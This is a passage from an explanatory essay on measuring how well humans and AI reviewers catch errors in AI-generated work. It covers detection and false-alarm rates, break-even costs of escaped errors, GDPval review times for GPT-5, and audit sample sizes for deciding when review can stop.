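| Cal, who rejects at random | 60% | 60% | 24 | 16 | 576 |

An organisation that measures only the detection rate would rate Ana and Cal equally and Ben above them both, but Ben may just be quicker to object. Psychologists separate skill from caution with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which converts the detection rate and the false-alarm rate to positions on a standard bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. It is 1.9 for Ana, 1.7 for Ben and 0 for Cal, so by this measure Ana is slightly better than Ben at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

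Ben may still be the better choice. He catches 8 more errors than Ana but raises 144 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra error. If a false alarm takes 10 minutes to resolve, each extra error takes three hours to catch. That is worthwhile if the error would harm a hospital patient, but probably not if it is a typo in an internal memo.

To measure false alarms, the organisation needs outputs that it knows are right. It can give reviewers some that experts have already confirmed, or ask a second expert to check a sample of the outputs that reviewers rejected. In ordinary work, many false alarms go unnoticed because nobody checks whether a rejected draft was correct.

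### Measuring time and escaped errors together

AI tools are usually promoted as a way to save time, and the easiest way to save time is to check less. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in 6 minutes. If the organisation measures only time, the second analyst appears to do better, even though that brief still contains both wrong figures.

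Lijo therefore recommends reporting two numbers. The first is the average time saved per task, measured until the worker hands over the finished work. The second is the increase in the share of finished work that contains an error. To measure the second, someone audits work done with and without AI, without knowing which is which. The audit includes work done without AI because people make mistakes without it too.

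If the tool saves time but lets through more errors, the two numbers give a break-even cost:

break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task ÷ extra errors per task

For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task and adds 3 errors per 100 tasks breaks even if each escaped error takes 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. It is worth using if the fix takes less time than that. An organisation only needs to know whether the fix takes more or less than ten hours, not exactly how long. A tool that is slower but reduces errors is worth using only if an error takes longer to fix than the break-even time.

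Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes each but made 24.5 more errors per 100 people, so they would break even if each error took about 47 minutes to fix, and few wrong recommendations to a client could be fixed that quickly.

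Organisations shouldn't rely on workers' own estimates of the time saved. In a 2025 METR study, experienced software developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. The choice of average also matters. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI made the typical task 19% slower but increased total working time by 24%.

### How review shrank a 90-fold speedup

GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of realistic office tasks from 44 occupations. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues used 220 of the tasks to estimate how much time AI could save. Experts reported taking an average of 404 minutes per task, while GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. GPT-5 was therefore about 90 times faster, not counting the time needed to check its work.

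Reviewing a draft took an expert 109 minutes on average. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to a human expert's in 39% of comparisons. If an expert reviews one draft and does the task by hand whenever the draft isn't better than human work, the expected time is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

| What happens to GPT-5's draft | Minutes per task | Speed compared with an expert alone |
|---|---|---|
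| Nobody reviews it | 4.5 | 90 times |
| An expert reviews it and redoes the task if it fails | 360 | 1.12 times |
| An expert reviews new drafts until one passes | 291 | 1.39 times |
| An expert reviews it, and it always passes | 113.5 | 3.56 times |

The last row is Lijo's upper limit for GPT-5 in this workflow. Even if the AI produced perfect drafts instantly, the work would be only 3.7 times as fast as an expert working alone, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each draft. A weaker model can make the work slower. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, an expert who tried one draft would take about 15% longer than one working alone.

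The 1.12 figure probably understates the speedup from GPT-5, because a draft can be good enough to use without being better than an expert's. Other experts rated only about 29% of a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts as bad or catastrophic. If experts redid only those, the speedup would be roughly 2.2. Patwardhan and colleagues also note that their calculation leaves out the review that human work often needs. Their review time comes from graders seeing a task for the first time, so an experienced supervisor might be faster.

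However, the calculation assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The experts rated about 3% of the losing drafts as catastrophic, or nearly 2% of all drafts. GDPval didn't measure how many of these catastrophic drafts a reviewer would miss, so nobody can calculate a break-even cost from it.

GPT-5 dates from 2025, and better models need less rework. As rework shrinks, review takes a larger share of the remaining time, so easier checking becomes more valuable. If better artifacts halved review time, the speedup with GPT-5 would rise only from 1.12x to 1.32x, but the maximum speedup, with a perfect and instant AI, would rise from 3.7x to 7.4x.

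### When an organisation can stop reviewing

Review is wasted effort if the AI almost never makes a mistake, but an organisation has to check a lot of work to establish that. Suppose experts audit n outputs and find no errors. If the AI's true error rate is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for q gives approximately:

q = 3/n

If an organisation audits 30 of an AI's outputs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the AI's error rate is below about 10%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 audits with no errors.

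The maximum acceptable error rate depends on how much harm errors do. In the earlier example from Lijo's search model, checking was worthwhile if the AI was wrong more than 0.85% of the time, so an organisation would need about 350 clean audits before it stopped checking. In his experiment with an AI reviewer, the threshold was 4.5%, which requires only about 67 clean audits. The AI that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 of them, which puts its error rate below about 2.1%. Those briefs covered only 20 sets of companies, so they provide less evidence than 140 unrelated briefs would. In a comparison on 20 of the briefs, the reviewer checked every figure and corrected none, and the process took 3.2 times as long as having a stronger model write the briefs alone.

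If experts find one error in 300 audits, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%, and getting it back below 1% takes about 475 audits in total, with no further errors. The organisation can't discard the error and restart the count, because with enough attempts even a poor system will produce 300 clean outputs in a row.

Good systems can also fail the test. An AI that is wrong 0.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of passing 300 audits without an error. An organisation that expects an error rate near its limit should plan a larger audit that allows a few errors.

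The result applies only to the kind of work audited. Finding no errors in 300 summaries of short contracts is little evidence that summaries of long ones are accurate, and a new model or a change in its instructions may require a new audit. Auditors can also miss errors. If they catch only 80% of them, finding none in 300 outputs shows that the error rate is below about 1.25%, not 1%. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, deployers will have to assign people to oversee those systems even if an audit finds no errors.

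### How these measurements can mislead

Seeded errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of seeded errors in which the brief used another company's figure, perhaps because the same number then appeared twice. It caught 44% to 67% of each other type. If an AI is wrong in 4% of items, a detection rate of 89% implies that 0.4% of items leave review with an error, while a rate of 44% implies 2.2%. An organisation could get either estimate depending on which errors it seeded. Omissions are especially easy to leave out of a test, because changing a number is simpler than removing a fact without leaving a gap in the text.

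The result is therefore worth checking against natural errors, for example by having two people review the same outputs separately. Suppose one finds 24 errors and the other finds 20, with 12 in common. The first reviewer caught 12 of the second's 20, which suggests a detection rate of 60% and a total of about 40 errors. But if both tend to miss the same difficult errors, the true total is higher and the detection rate lower.

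An organisation can also have experts audit a random sample of outputs that have passed review. This directly measures the errors that reviewers missed, but it needs a large sample. For example, finding 5 errors in 300 approved outputs would give an estimated error rate of 1.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 3.8%.

Reviewers who know about a test may also check more carefully than usual. Hiding which outputs contain seeded errors helps, but they may still be careful with everything. The organisation can avoid this problem by auditing work that reviewers approved before it announced the test. It can also compare how long they spend on each item before and during the test. If the average rises from two minutes to five, the measured detection rate probably doesn't describe their normal work.

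Finally, tests usually contain far more errors than everyday work does, as the experiments with mammograms and agent traces did. Because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, detection rates from these tests may overstate how many errors reviewers catch in everyday work. Lijo's experiment can't show how large this difference is for AI reviewers, because only one of the briefs in its two lowest-error conditions contained an error.

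Seeding can create the same problem inside an organisation. If 4% of outputs are already wrong, adding 50 errors to 1,000 outputs more than doubles the error rate, to about 9%. Spreading them over 5,000 outputs raises it only to about 5%, but the test takes five times as long. This matters less if the organisation seeds errors permanently, because its reviewers will always see the higher error rate. If it stops after a month, they may go back to missing more errors.
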